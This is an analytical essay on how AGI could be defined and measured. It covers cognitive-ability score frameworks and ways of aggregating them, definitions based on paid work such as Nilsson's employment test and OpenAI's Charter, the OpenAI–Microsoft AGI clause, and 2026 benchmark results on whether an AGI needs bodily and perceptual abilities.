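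Most of the points GPT-5 lost were for memory, sight and sound. Khoja and Hiscott (2025) report in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* that it scored 70.8% on part of a spatial reasoning test, where people average 88.9%. Khoja, who also worked on the definition, thought that ordinary engineering would close most of the gaps, but that long-term memory would need a breakthrough. He gave even odds that a model would score above 95% under the definition by the end of 2028. He later added a note to the essay saying that newer models had made him more confident, but he gave no new scores.

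The theory describes which abilities go together in people, but they needn't go together in a machine. A person who can do university mathematics can almost certainly remember a conversation from the day before. GPT-5 had full marks for mathematics and none for storing memories, so its score in one area was a poor guide to its score in another. The list is still useful, since a definition based on human abilities has to get its list from research on people. But a tester can't skip the easy tasks just because the system has managed the hard ones. Hendrycks and colleagues include many tasks that people find trivial, which seems right.

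The theory doesn't set weights for the ten abilities, so Hendrycks and colleagues weighted them equally to reward breadth. They accept that other weights could be reasonable. The weights given to specific skills within each ability can look odd. Planning is worth 1% of the total, the same as moving a mouse pointer quickly, and working out what other people believe is worth 2%, the same as arithmetic.

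The theory also doesn't explain why Hendrycks and colleagues chose to leave touch and movement out of their definition. Some fuller versions of the theory include both, and Kevin McGrew, a co-author of the definition, helped write one of them.

### Adding up the scores

Suppose a system gets full marks on nine of the ten abilities but can't store new memories. Adding up its marks gives 9 × 10% + 0%, or 90%, while scoring it by its weakest ability gives 0%. Hendrycks and colleagues use the same example to warn against relying on the total, since such a system would have a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing all ten scores.

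Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a compromise between adding and taking the minimum. The ten scores s₁ to s₁₀, written as fractions of full marks, go into this formula:

S(r) = ((s₁^r + s₂^r + … + s₁₀^r) / 10)^(1/r)

When r is 1, this is the ordinary average. As r falls, low scores pull the result down more, and when r is extremely negative, the result is close to the lowest score. When r is 0, the formula would divide by zero, so Fourati instead uses the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together.

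A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with one millionth. The system with no memory then scores 90% when r is 1, 81% when r is ½, about 25% when r is 0 and almost zero when r is −1. Fourati's final measure is the average of S(r) over all values of r from −1 to 1, which is about 38% for this system. GPT-4 scores 7% on this measure instead of 27%, and GPT-5 scores 24% instead of 58% (its total in an early version of the definition).

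The direction of the change makes sense, but the exact numbers mean little. Fourati chose one millionth to keep the calculation stable. With one thousandth, the system with no memory would score 50% when r is 0, twice its earlier score, although its abilities would be the same. Fourati also points out that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles, where two versions of the model scored about 10% and 18%. This is weak support, because there is no particular reason to expect a score on one kind of puzzle to match an average over ten abilities.

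Fourati's underlying claim is that general intelligence requires having no crippling weakness. This standard is too strict for people. A blind historian would score close to zero if judged by her weakest ability, but nobody would say she lacked general intelligence. A missing ability matters more when more tasks depend on it, and a great many depend on remembering what happened yesterday. Neither the total score nor the lowest score measures how many tasks depend on an ability. Measuring that would require testing the system on actual tasks and counting how many it fails because of the missing ability.

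### Ten faculties and a sample of adults

Burnell and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, also have a list of ten in their 2026 framework, but they drew it from psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science more broadly. Eight of their faculties are basic:

- Perception, which is taking in information through the senses.
- Generation, which is producing speech, text, movements and computer commands.
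- Attention.
- Learning.
- Memory.
- Reasoning.
- Metacognition, which is knowing about and managing one's own thinking.
- Executive functions, such as planning and resisting habits.

The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones. Speed is not on the list because it depends partly on hardware, but Burnell and colleagues want testers to measure it too.

Under one proposal, testers would give a system a wide set of tests, and give the same tests under the same conditions to a large sample of people, representative of adults with at least the equivalent of a high-school education. For each of ten faculties, they would calculate the percentage of the sample that the system beats. The results would form a profile with no overall score.

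The result depends heavily on which people a system is compared with. A system might translate French better than 95% of Burnell and colleagues' sample, because most people don't speak French, and still be worse than the median translator. It would then fall short of "Competent" at that task in the levels of Morris and colleagues. Hendrycks and colleagues instead use a single well-educated adult as the standard, who might not speak French either.

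Burnell and colleagues describe one profile in which a system beats the median on all ten faculties, and they write that it can match at least half the sample. That is true of each faculty separately, but far fewer than half of people would beat the median on all ten. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would, because the chance would halve with each faculty. The real share must be higher, since people who are good at one faculty tend to be good at others, but it is probably still small.

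The framework had no results when it came out. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the available tests for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition, and were working with academics to fill them.

Burnell and colleagues also disagree with Hendrycks and colleagues about workarounds. Some systems make up for a lack of lasting memory by processing a huge amount of text at once or looking things up in a database. Hendrycks and colleagues call these "capability contortions" that give an illusion of generality, and argue that they fail on tasks lasting days or weeks. Burnell and colleagues want to test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because that is what people will use. But they acknowledge that a history test no longer measures a system's memory if the system can search the internet during the test.

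The software used to run a model can greatly affect its test score. AGI Society reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a system can work out the rules of unfamiliar environments, when it ran in the organisers' standard software. It scored 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. A tester who saw only the first result might have blamed the model for a weakness in the software.

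### Which of the disputed tasks each list covers

Each of these frameworks covers some of the perceptual, embodied, artistic, practical, social and political tasks that people disagree about, but none is organised around them. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (2012), by Sam Adams, Ben Goertzel and ten colleagues, gives an older and wider list as part of a road map for the field. Its 14 areas of competence include physical action, motivation, emotion, social interaction and building things, along with memory and reasoning. Adams and his colleagues had child development in mind, and one test they suggested was having a robot learn in a preschool.

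| Framework | Perceptual | Embodied | Artistic | Practical | Social | Political |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Not specified | Optional | Creativity, as a suggested test | Partly, through realistic tasks | Yes, as suggested tests | Not mentioned |
| *A Definition of AGI* | Sight and hearing | Almost none | Partly: pictures, music, writing | Partly: planning, thinking of solutions | Partly: beliefs, facial expressions | Only knowledge about politics |
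| Burnell and colleagues | Sight and hearing in detail | Motor control and tool use | No separate faculty | Yes | Yes, a whole faculty | Partly: negotiation, persuasion |
| Adams and colleagues | Sight, hearing and touch | Yes | Partly: inventing and building | Yes | Yes, including emotion | Partly: organising groups |

The political column is the emptiest. A system could get full marks under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition by describing how Iran's Guardian Council works, without helping two people reach an agreement. Burnell and colleagues list negotiation, which comes closer, but getting an apartment block to agree on a new roof also requires a way to make the decision binding when three residents still object. The artistic and social columns are uneven, partly because some abilities are hard to measure. Burnell and colleagues, for example, think creativity may be too subjective to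 test on its own, so they would test related abilities such as flexible thinking.

The line between cognitive and physical tasks is also not always clear. Hendrycks and colleagues exclude motor skills, but they test whether a system can keep to a musical beat by playing or humming along, and how many circles it can draw with a mouse in 20 seconds. A person needs good control of the voice or hand to do these tasks. A program can send sounds and pointer positions directly, so the tests measure something different in a machine. Hendrycks and colleagues also ask which path a zip should follow to close a suitcase. This requires knowledge about moving objects, but the system only has to pick an answer from a picture.

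Burnell and colleagues list the ability to control a body or a robot under the faculty of generation, with writing and speech. They also say that a system with a serious weakness in any of the ten faculties probably can't do some things most people can. This doesn't settle whether an AGI needs motor control, because they leave open how to combine the abilities within a faculty. If testers simply averaged them, a system that wrote and spoke excellently but had no motor control might still do well on generation. Burnell and colleagues are less strict about the senses, saying that a system may not need all of them to behave intelligently. They mention touch and smell as useful for cooking and manufacturing but don't describe either in detail.

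### Yes or no, or five degrees

Many possible systems fall between Morris and colleagues' two categories of breadth, narrow and general. A program that could do all the paperwork in a law firm but nothing else would be narrow because its set of tasks is "clearly scoped", but also general because it covers quite a wide range of tasks.

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* uses a five-level scale of generality. On this scale, the law-firm program can rank above AlphaGo and below a system that also writes music and diagnoses diseases, without anyone having to decide whether it is "general". People can still disagree about where each level begins, but a mistake about one boundary matters less when it moves a system by one level than when it decides whether the system is an AGI.

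A percentage mixes breadth with depth, although it looks more precise. A system could score 57% by being mediocre at all ten abilities, or by being perfect at five, fairly good at a sixth and useless at the other four. Reporting five degrees of generality separately from performance would distinguish these two systems.

Breadth also shouldn't be used as a measure of importance. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, who proposed the five levels, point out that generality alone isn't enough for a technology to transform society. The technology also has to keep improving, spread through the economy and lead to other inventions. It is better to describe systems by their degree of generality, and a yes-or-no answer is needed only when something depends on it, such as a contract or a law.

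### Whether language gives access to everything else

In 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, a co-author of the standard AI textbook, argued that language models were already general enough to be AGIs. Morris and colleagues summarise their reasons: the models can discuss many topics, carry out many tasks, handle images as well as text, work in several languages and learn a task from a few examples. The argument rests on the idea, which Agüera y Arcas also put to Musser, that a system that has mastered language can attempt almost any task because people can describe almost any task in words.

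Morris and colleagues object that a model that attempts programming or mathematics but often gets it wrong should not count as general yet. This is partly a disagreement about words, since Agüera y Arcas and Norvig were describing breadth, while Morris and colleagues also require a minimum level of performance.

Another objection is that people can lose language and keep other abilities. In *Agrammatic but Numerate* (2005), Rosemary Varley and colleagues tested three men with extensive damage to the left side of the brain. They had severe difficulty with grammar but could still do arithmetic, including problems in which brackets determine the order of the steps. The Soviet composer Vissarion Shebalin continued to write music after strokes that badly damaged his ability to speak and understand speech. Mathematics and music therefore can't simply be forms of language in the human brain.

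But these cases don't refute the gateway argument. They show that people can do some tasks without language once they have learned them, whereas the argument is that language is enough to get a machine started on nearly all tasks. A machine might learn arithmetic from text even though people do it with parts of the brain not used for language. People with the opposite pattern are a better test, and they show that, in people at least, good language doesn't guarantee other abilities. Those with Williams syndrome, a genetic condition, often speak fluently but have great trouble copying a simple drawing or assembling a pattern of blocks.

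GPT-5 had a similar pattern in 2025, with full marks for reading and writing but none for visual reasoning or storing memories. Khoja and Hiscott describe how the leading models of the time did worse than most people on Raven's Progressive Matrices, an IQ test in which people complete a pattern of shapes. When the models got the same puzzles as written descriptions, their scores rose by 15 to 40 points and they did better than most people. But somebody first had to look at the shapes and put them into words, and in many jobs that step is the hard part. A language model could probably suggest what to do about a damp patch behind a boiler, and a plumber could easily describe the patch to it, but only after spotting it.

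## Definitions based on paid work

The other common way to limit the required tasks is to include only those that people do for pay. Jobs usually combine several of these tasks. A plumber, for example, has to find the damp patch and know what to do about it. A definition based on paid work doesn't require a theory of the mind, because employers and customers have already shown which tasks they consider worth paying for.

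### The employment test

In 2005 Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, proposed an "employment test" to replace the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. The tester takes a list of the jobs people do and works out what fraction of them machines can do acceptably. If machines could do 300 jobs out of 1,500, they would score 20%.

The Foresight Institute quotes Nilsson's proposal at length, including a sample of 22 job titles from America's Job Bank. In the lecture slides *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*, Nilsson (2008) used the same sample and put the full list at more than 1,500 jobs. The sample includes proofreader and computer programmer, but also dishwasher, roofer's helper, and marriage and family counselor. Eight of the 22 jobs are mainly physical, and a few others, such as security guard, mostly require someone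 to be present. Nilsson expected some colleagues to object that nobody would ever automate all of these jobs, and he answered, "Just what do you think human-level AI means?", since people do all of them.

He then relaxed the test to require only that machines be able to take over the jobs, whether or not anyone has let them, according to *What is AGI?* (2013) from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). That is sensible, since a hotel might keep a human receptionist because the guests like her, and many jobs on any list will eventually disappear, as making buggy whips did. But somebody then has to test what the machines could do, and MIRI suggests a vocational exam for each job, such as the written and driving tests for an American commercial driver's licence. An exam covers much less than a job does. For example, a truck driver may have to explain to a warehouse manager why a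 delivery is four hours late, which isn't part of the driving test.

### "Most economically valuable work"

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". This definition is stricter than Nilsson's about quality, because the systems must do better than people rather than just acceptably, but looser about scope, because they only have to do "most" of the work.

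People tend to change this definition when they restate it. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that AGI originally meant a system that could do any economically valuable task at least as well as a person, which includes every job. Fortune (2025) reported OpenAI's definition as covering most economically valuable cognitive tasks, which excludes physical work such as roofing.

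The Charter doesn't explain how to count "most". Suppose 60 people on an island do physical jobs for 20 hours a week at $15 an hour, and 40 people do office jobs for 40 hours a week at $45 an hour. A machine can do all the office work and none of the physical work.

| What is counted | Office work | Physical work |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 40% | 60% |
| Hours | 57% | 43% |
| Wages | 80% | 20% |

The machine can do most of the island's work as measured by hours or wages, but it can't do most of the jobs. Counting job titles, as in Nilsson's list, could give almost any result, because one title might cover fifty dishwashers and another a single geographer.

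It also matters whether a definition counts whole jobs or the tasks within them. Karpathy gave the example of radiologists, whose profession the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had expected to disappear. Computer vision became very good at recognising what is in a scan, but the number of radiologists kept growing because the job also involves patients and other messy work. In call centres, Karpathy expected AI to handle about 80% of the volume and pass the rest to people. If every job went this way, AI would do most of the work but could not do any whole job.

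"Valuable" is even harder to define, because prices change when machines take over. Once a program can translate a contract for a few cents, translating contracts makes up a much smaller share of what people earn, while the remaining human work may become more expensive. Patel suggested that if AI did 99% of a job and only a trained specialist could do the last 1%, the specialist's wages might rise steeply until AI could do that part too. A system could therefore improve every year and still fall short of "most" work as measured by current wages. Fixing the list of jobs and their wages at some date would solve this, but the Charter doesn't specify a date.

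### How much work is physical

Karpathy liked the original definition but objected to later changes to it. He said that "the first concession" people make is to exclude all physical work, and he considered it a major one. He guessed that only 10% to 20% of the economy is knowledge work that someone could do from home, though he said he didn't know the numbers. He added that even this share would be worth a few trillion dollars a year in the United States alone.

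If his guess is right, a system must be able to do physical work to meet the Charter's definition. A machine that did everything people can do from home would do at most a fifth of the economy's work, and the definition requires "most" of it. But if more than half of economically valuable work is done at a computer, a system could meet the definition without moving an object. So whether the Charter requires robots depends partly on labour statistics, and on whether one counts jobs, hours or wages.

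The US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes employment and wages for 831 occupations, which allows a rough check on Karpathy's guess. In *GDPval*, an OpenAI study, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) picked 44 of these occupations that are "predominantly digital" and found that workers in them earn a total of about $3 trillion a year. That is about a tenth of US GDP, and a larger share of all pay, since much of GDP isn't pay. The 44 exclude many other office jobs, so Karpathy's lower figure is probably too low.

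Some of the $3 trillion pays for work away from a computer, because Patwardhan and colleagues counted an occupation as digital if at least 60% of its tasks were, weighted by importance and frequency. An AI model labeled each task as digital or not. Work that people can't do from home isn't necessarily physical either. A receptionist has to be at the front desk but spends most of the day talking and typing. The share of work that is mainly physical must therefore be smaller than the 80% to 90% left over from Karpathy's guess. It is probably smaller still when measured by wages, because many physical jobs, like dishwashing, pay badly.

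### How researchers sample paid work

GDPval is also the name of the test that Patwardhan and colleagues built from those 44 occupations. They took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP and chose up to five digital occupations from each, picking those with the largest total pay. The GDP threshold excludes farming, which makes up only about 1% of GDP, and the digital requirement excludes dishwashing. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. A typical task takes an expert about seven hours.

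Other professionals compared the models' work with a human expert's, without knowing which was which. In October 2025 the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, did at least as well as the expert on 47.6% of the 220 public tasks. Much stronger models have come out since.

The test leaves out manual work and any task that needs a lot of unwritten know-how, private data, a company's own software or communication between people. The instructions contain all the background, and the model produces its work without any clarifying questions. In a real job, finding out what the boss wants can take longer than doing it. When Patwardhan and colleagues gave a model less background, it did worse.

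Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, started from the 64 job categories on Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers. They dropped categories where the work is physical (such as local photography), the results take time to judge (such as improving a website's search ranking), or the output is hard to inspect in a web browser (such as back-end programming). They also left out work that involves dealing with a client or a team, such as tutoring and project management. They got most of the final 240 projects by buying copies of past work from freelancers. The projects cover 23 of the 64 categories, including architecture, animation and audio production. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours and cost $200.

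An AI completes a project if at least two of three evaluators think that a reasonable client would accept its work and that the work meets the brief as well as the human version did. At the launch in October 2025, the best system, the agent Manus, completed 2.5% of projects. Some failures were basic, such as a video that lasted 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes. By July 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, or 16.1%, according to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 464*. Both give 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5.

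In October 2025, AI could do about half of the paid digital work in one sample and almost none in another. Mazeika and colleagues describe GDPval's tasks as ones that many professions share, such as writing and searching the web. Their own index has far more design, video and 3D work, and leaves out some of the programming that AI was already good at. Neither sample is obviously the right one, and the Charter has no criterion for choosing between them.

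The index also gives a real example of how counting jobs differs from counting money. At launch, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each completed 2.1% of the projects. The projects Sonnet completed had cost clients $1,280 and Grok's had cost $858, out of about $144,000 for the whole collection. By value, Sonnet completed about 0.9% of the work and Grok about 0.6%, because both mostly succeeded on cheap projects.

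Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on both tests to correlate with real usefulness. But they point out that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a high score wouldn't mean that AI could take over a whole profession. Mazeika and colleagues likewise say that their own index could reach 100% while AI was still worse than people at the kinds of remote work the index omits.

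However, they give a good reason to think that automating enough jobs would be evidence of general intelligence. Electronic calculators replaced the people who did sums for a living, but the calculators couldn't learn other jobs as those people did. A system that could do all of today's remote work would probably have general skills that let it learn tomorrow's jobs too, unless its developers had tuned it to the existing ones. This seems right, but the argument applies only to a system that can do nearly all remote work, and 240 projects cover far less than that.

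### Tasks outside the market

A grandmother who looks after a toddler unpaid does much the same work as a nanny who charges $20 an hour. If economically valuable work means any kind of task that someone is paid to do, childcare is one of the required tasks, whoever does it. If tasks are weighted by the wages paid for them, the grandmother's hours add nothing to the weight of childcare, and two families could increase that weight by paying each other to look after each other's children.

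Friendship and citizenship are harder to cover with a definition based on paid work, because people aren't paid to be friends or to vote. Yet it takes intelligence to tell a friend that his business idea is bad, or to decide which of two candidates to believe. Paid jobs do require some of the same abilities; a marriage counselor, for example, needs much of the tact that a friend needs. Nilsson's full list therefore covers more of life outside work than one might expect. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index cover much less of it, because both leave out the jobs that consist of dealing with people.

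### Human-level and economy-level AI

The main objection to all these definitions is that no person could meet them. *A Definition of AGI* distinguishes human-level AI, which has the abilities of one well-educated adult, from economy-level AI, which has the specialised know-how of everyone put together. A chemistry teacher can't fly an airliner, repair small engines or audit a bank, but this doesn't count against her general intelligence. Yet a machine with exactly her abilities would fail the employment test almost completely.

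MIRI concedes that the test is "a bit 'unfair'" for this reason. It answers that many unusually skilled people could pass nearly all the exams if they had a lifetime to train for each one, and that a machine with a near-perfect memory and no need for sleep should train much faster. This answer makes the test fairer by turning it into a test of learning, since the chemistry teacher who can't fly an airliner could probably learn to.

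People who prefer the economic definitions can reply that paid work is observable. A client either accepts a floor plan or sends it back, and nobody first has to decide whether planning should count for 1% of intelligence or 10%. This is an advantage over a list of mental abilities, but a limited one, because whether anyone hires a machine depends on laws, habits and prices as well as on what the machine can do. Patwardhan and colleagues note that inventions like electricity can take decades to spread through an economy, so they test models directly instead of waiting to see who uses them. But researchers then have to choose the tasks and rely on judges, who can disagree. When two experts graded the same pair of GDPval answers, they agreed only 71% of the time.

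### The clause in Microsoft's contract

For several years, a lot of money depended on how AGI was defined. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI planned to license only "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft, which stood to lose its rights to the technology once AGI arrived. Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide when AGI had arrived, and Fortune reports that Microsoft worried OpenAI would announce it too early.

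The Charter's wording was too loose for this purpose. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, recounts a news report that OpenAI and Microsoft agreed on a financial test in 2023, under which OpenAI would have AGI when its systems could generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion.

Profit is easy to observe, but it doesn't measure breadth. A search engine can earn billions from advertising, and nobody calls it an AGI. Patel noted in 2025 that AI companies' revenue from selling developers access to their models came overwhelmingly from coding, so a model might have passed the test with almost no customers except programmers. Machines that could do every job on Nilsson's list might also fail the test, because if several companies had them, competition could push prices so low that none of the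 companies made much profit.

In *The Myth of AGI*, Hanna and Bender (2025) mention the $100 billion figure while arguing that most definitions of AGI suit either the finances of the people trying to build it or the beliefs of a fringe movement. The profit test fits the first description, though commercial contracts are expected to be about money. The Charter's definition fits that description less well, because OpenAI published the Charter a year before Microsoft invested.

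OpenAI (2025) announced in October that a panel of independent experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. OpenAI would stop sharing revenue with Microsoft once the panel verified that AGI had been reached, but Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032 either way. In February 2026 the companies said that the contract's definition of AGI was unchanged, but in April they amended the contract again. OpenAI (2026) said that the revenue payments would now continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took this to mean that the AGI clause was no longer in effect.

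OpenAI also published a new statement of principles that April. According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), the statement put less emphasis on AGI than the Charter had, though the Charter stayed on the company's website. When Greg Brockman welcomed reporters to "the AGI era" in September, one asked whether this was a formal declaration. He replied that the term no longer had anything to do with the Microsoft agreement and had become more of a spiritual concept, according to Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026).

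## Whether perception and bodily action are required

Karpathy's "first concession", leaving out physical work, isn't limited to economic definitions. Most definitions based on cognitive tasks make it too. People who reject it say that an AGI needs a body, which can mean any of the following:

- Acting in the world is part of what general intelligence is.
- A system has to have had a body in order to become generally intelligent.
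- Bodily tasks are the best evidence of general intelligence.

Someone can believe any one of these claims without believing the others. A teacher might think that children must handle real blocks to learn geometry, without thinking that handling blocks is part of geometry. A doctor can treat a patient's walking speed as evidence about her heart, even though walking is not a function of the heart.

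### Whether acting is part of general intelligence

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a commentary in Nature, Chen, Belkin and two colleagues at the University of California San Diego (2026) argue that general intelligence doesn't require a body and that current language models already have it. They start from a common informal definition, a system that can do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". According to Johnson, who wrote about the commentary for the university, they look for strong performance in several areas, such as mathematics, language, practical reasoning and creative work. They don't require perfection, since no person is perfect.

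One objection they consider is that language models have no bodies. A reader copied out their reply in the comments under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on a philosophy news site. It has three main examples:

- People would call an alien intelligent if it had no body and communicated by radio.
- They would say the same of a brain that someone kept alive in a vat.
- The physicist Stephen Hawking interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesized speech, and this did not make him any less intelligent.

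Chen and colleagues conclude that motor abilities are "separable from general intelligence", and that people who require a body for general intelligence have an anthropocentric bias, which they seem to apply only to AI. Johnson mentions another of their examples, the octopus, which can control its eight arms independently. People can't do this, but nobody considers it a gap in human intelligence.

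Daniel Story, another reader of Daily Nous, found the accusation of bias puzzling, because Chen and colleagues define AGI by what humans can do, and one thing people do with their brains is control their bodies. Story argues that under such a definition, the alien could be intelligent and still not count as an AGI, because it would lack an ability that people have.

Chen and colleagues could answer that their definition covers only "almost all" tasks, so a system can miss a few. But a system that can't control a body misses cooking, nursing, driving and plumbing, which is more than a few. They could also answer that motor control isn't a cognitive task. That reply is better and doesn't need the accusation of bias, but it depends on what counts as cognitive.

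Will Conner, also commenting on Daily Nous, objected that the alien and the brain in the vat show only that something can be intelligent without moving, whereas Chen and colleagues needed to show that it can be *generally* intelligent. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post about the same commentary, criticizes a similar unjustified shift from "general intelligence" to "AGI".

The objection is fair, but it matters less if generality comes in degrees. Suppose the alien can answer questions on every subject, but after years of practice controlling a good robot, it still can't put a cup on a shelf. Most people would still call it intelligent, and probably general too. But it would be less general than an otherwise identical alien that could move the cup, because it would lack an ability that people have.

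Hawking is a weaker example than the alien. Motor neurone disease paralysed him, but he had walked and written by hand as a young man, and he could presumably have told a helper how to put a cup on a shelf and corrected her if she chose the wrong one. His case shows that a mind can do without working limbs, which is different from an AI being unable to use a working robot.

The way people talk gives some support to Chen and colleagues. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (Pothos and Widdows, 2025) points out that we don't call a person intelligent for learning to walk or ride a bicycle, just as we don't call a pigeon intelligent for flying home from 100 kilometres away. It also describes a long European tradition of looking for intelligence in written work. By the 1600s, scholars counted Leibniz's calculus among his contributions to science, but not his mine pumps. However, people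 may overlook walking only because nearly everyone can do it. Nearly everyone can also remember yesterday's conversation, and a machine that couldn't would lack something important.

Conner also objected that, as he understands it, people connect general intelligence with bodies because it requires "receiving and responding adaptively to feedback from one's environment". This objection doesn't depend on limbs. He doesn't think the requirement is anthropocentric, since many experts are willing to call some molluscs intelligent.

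This is a good objection to a system that only answers questions. Chen and colleagues compare language models to the Oracle of Delphi, which spoke only when someone consulted it. But a program that writes code, runs it, reads the error message and tries again is already responding to its environment without a body. The physical world adds feedback that is harder to deal with. A cook can't undo dropping an egg the way a programmer can undo a change, and the pan keeps getting hotter while she thinks.

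### Separating the robot from its controller

Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to measure the mind, not the motors and sensors, and remote control offers a way to separate them. A person operates the robot from another room, seeing only what its cameras show. If she can fold a towel this way, the robot's motors and cameras are good enough for the task. If the AI can't fold one with the same robot, the problem must be in the AI or in its connection to the robot.

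Robotics companies routinely do half of this experiment. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, an interview with the designer of a set of robot challenges, describes the usual way to train a robot. Somebody steers it through a task hundreds of times, engineers train a model on the recordings, and the robot can then do the task by itself. Training doesn't change the motors or cameras, so the missing part must have been the software.

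The designer also overestimated how much hardware the tasks required. He thought a robot would need to sense force to insert a key or spread peanut butter. Robots at the company Physical Intelligence did both using only cameras, after their developers gave them more demonstrations.

The experiment is fair only if the person and the AI have the same controls. In work that predates the GPT-6 models, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team tried several ways of connecting language models to robots. The models mostly failed when they had to control the robot's joints directly. They could complete real navigation and manipulation tasks when they supervised a pretrained controller, which is software that has already learned to turn simple commands into movements.

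A person would also do badly if she had to type in an angle for every joint of a humanoid robot several times a second. When she reaches for a cup with her own hand, her nervous system sets how hard each muscle pulls without her having to decide. A pretrained controller does roughly the same for a language model, so it seems reasonable to test the two together. This fits Burnell and colleagues' view that testers should judge a whole system, including its built-in tools.

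Delays are another complication. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay about language models that steer robots, attributes the long gaps between commands to slow thinking and limited internet speeds. Slow thinking is a problem with the AI, but a slow connection is a problem with the equipment, since it would hamper a human operator too.

Motor tests measure a robot and its controller together, but testers can find out which one caused a failure. This weakens the case for excluding motor skill on principle. Testers can still reasonably leave it out of a particular test because robots are expensive or because the test is meant to measure something else.

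### What AI could do with robots in late 2026

General-purpose language models became much better at controlling robots in the autumn of 2026. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3. *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) reports that an OpenAI employee connected it to a cheap robot arm the following week, gave it some paintbrushes and asked the model to paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a picture. Williams called the results after five rounds "astonishingly good".

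By November 2026, language models held the top two places in a ranking of robot controllers, ahead of every system designed specifically for robots, according to Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026). Playground sells evaluations of robot models, so it has an interest in the subject. On five benchmarks, it tracked the share of tasks that the best system could complete at least 80% of the time. The share rose from 17% to 25% in the year to August 2026, then to 43% in the next three months. Most tasks with real robots remained unsolved.

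Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) shows how uneven these abilities are. Each model controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, the model had five practice episodes, from which it could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 test episodes, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded in 43.

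| Task | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Walking | The robot reaches a goal | Every model did it every time |
| Toy piano | The last keys it presses match a given melody | Most models did it in most episodes, and GPT-6.2 Astra every time |
| Abacus | The beads show the correct sum | GPT-6.2 Astra did it every time |
| Conveyor | A part sits firmly on the cart that the conveyor brings | GPT-6.2 Astra did it every time |
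| Dishwasher | A dish rests in the rack | 5 successes in 90 episodes, for all models together |
| Laundry | Every piece is in the washing machine | No model finished with even one piece inside |

The walking, piano, abacus and conveyor tasks account for 40 of GPT-6.2 Astra's 61 successes. The abacus task involves adding two numbers, which is easy for a language model, and moving beads that can only slide along their rods. Laundry requires hardly any verbal reasoning, but a shirt changes shape whenever the robot touches it.

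Real robots have begun to handle soft objects, though. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports on a test by the robotics company XDOF, in which a model operates a two-armed robot and tries each of 16 tasks 30 times. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 19.6% of attempts, and two months later GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 41.2%. The newer model also tied a knot in a rope and spread out a T-shirt. Other models had failed to spread out the T-shirt in all 143 valid attempts. Some of the tasks are small puzzles, such as bringing a soft toy within reach by pulling the towel it is lying on.

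Google DeepMind reported a much higher figure, a 96% success rate, for a much narrower job. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced the company's newest vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and instructions into movements. According to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a humanoid robot running the model worked on production lines at Mercedes-Benz plants in Hungary and Germany. The robot picked metal brackets out of bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed them, while a second model kept track of the overall job. Google DeepMind didn't disclose how many attempts the robot made or how long they took.

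A high score on one bodily task is a poor guide to performance on others. humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* gives the company's figures for the previous version of the model, which unscrewed a light bulb in 92% of attempts but screwed in a bulb in only 36%, although almost anyone who can do the first can also do the second. It succeeded with a dustpan in 32% of attempts.

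### Perception

Chen and colleagues' examples don't show that a system can do without perception. Hawking could see and hear, and the alien receives radio messages. In the usual version of the brain-in-a-vat story, a computer feeds the brain artificial sensations.

There is a stronger case for requiring perceptual tasks than bodily ones, because nearly everyone agrees that people use their minds to recognise things. But no single sense can be essential. Blind people and deaf people have general intelligence, so it would be odd to deny it to a machine merely because it had no camera or microphone. If a machine had a camera but couldn't make sense of the pictures, that would count against it. As with motors, testers can check this by giving a person the same pictures and seeing what she can make of them.

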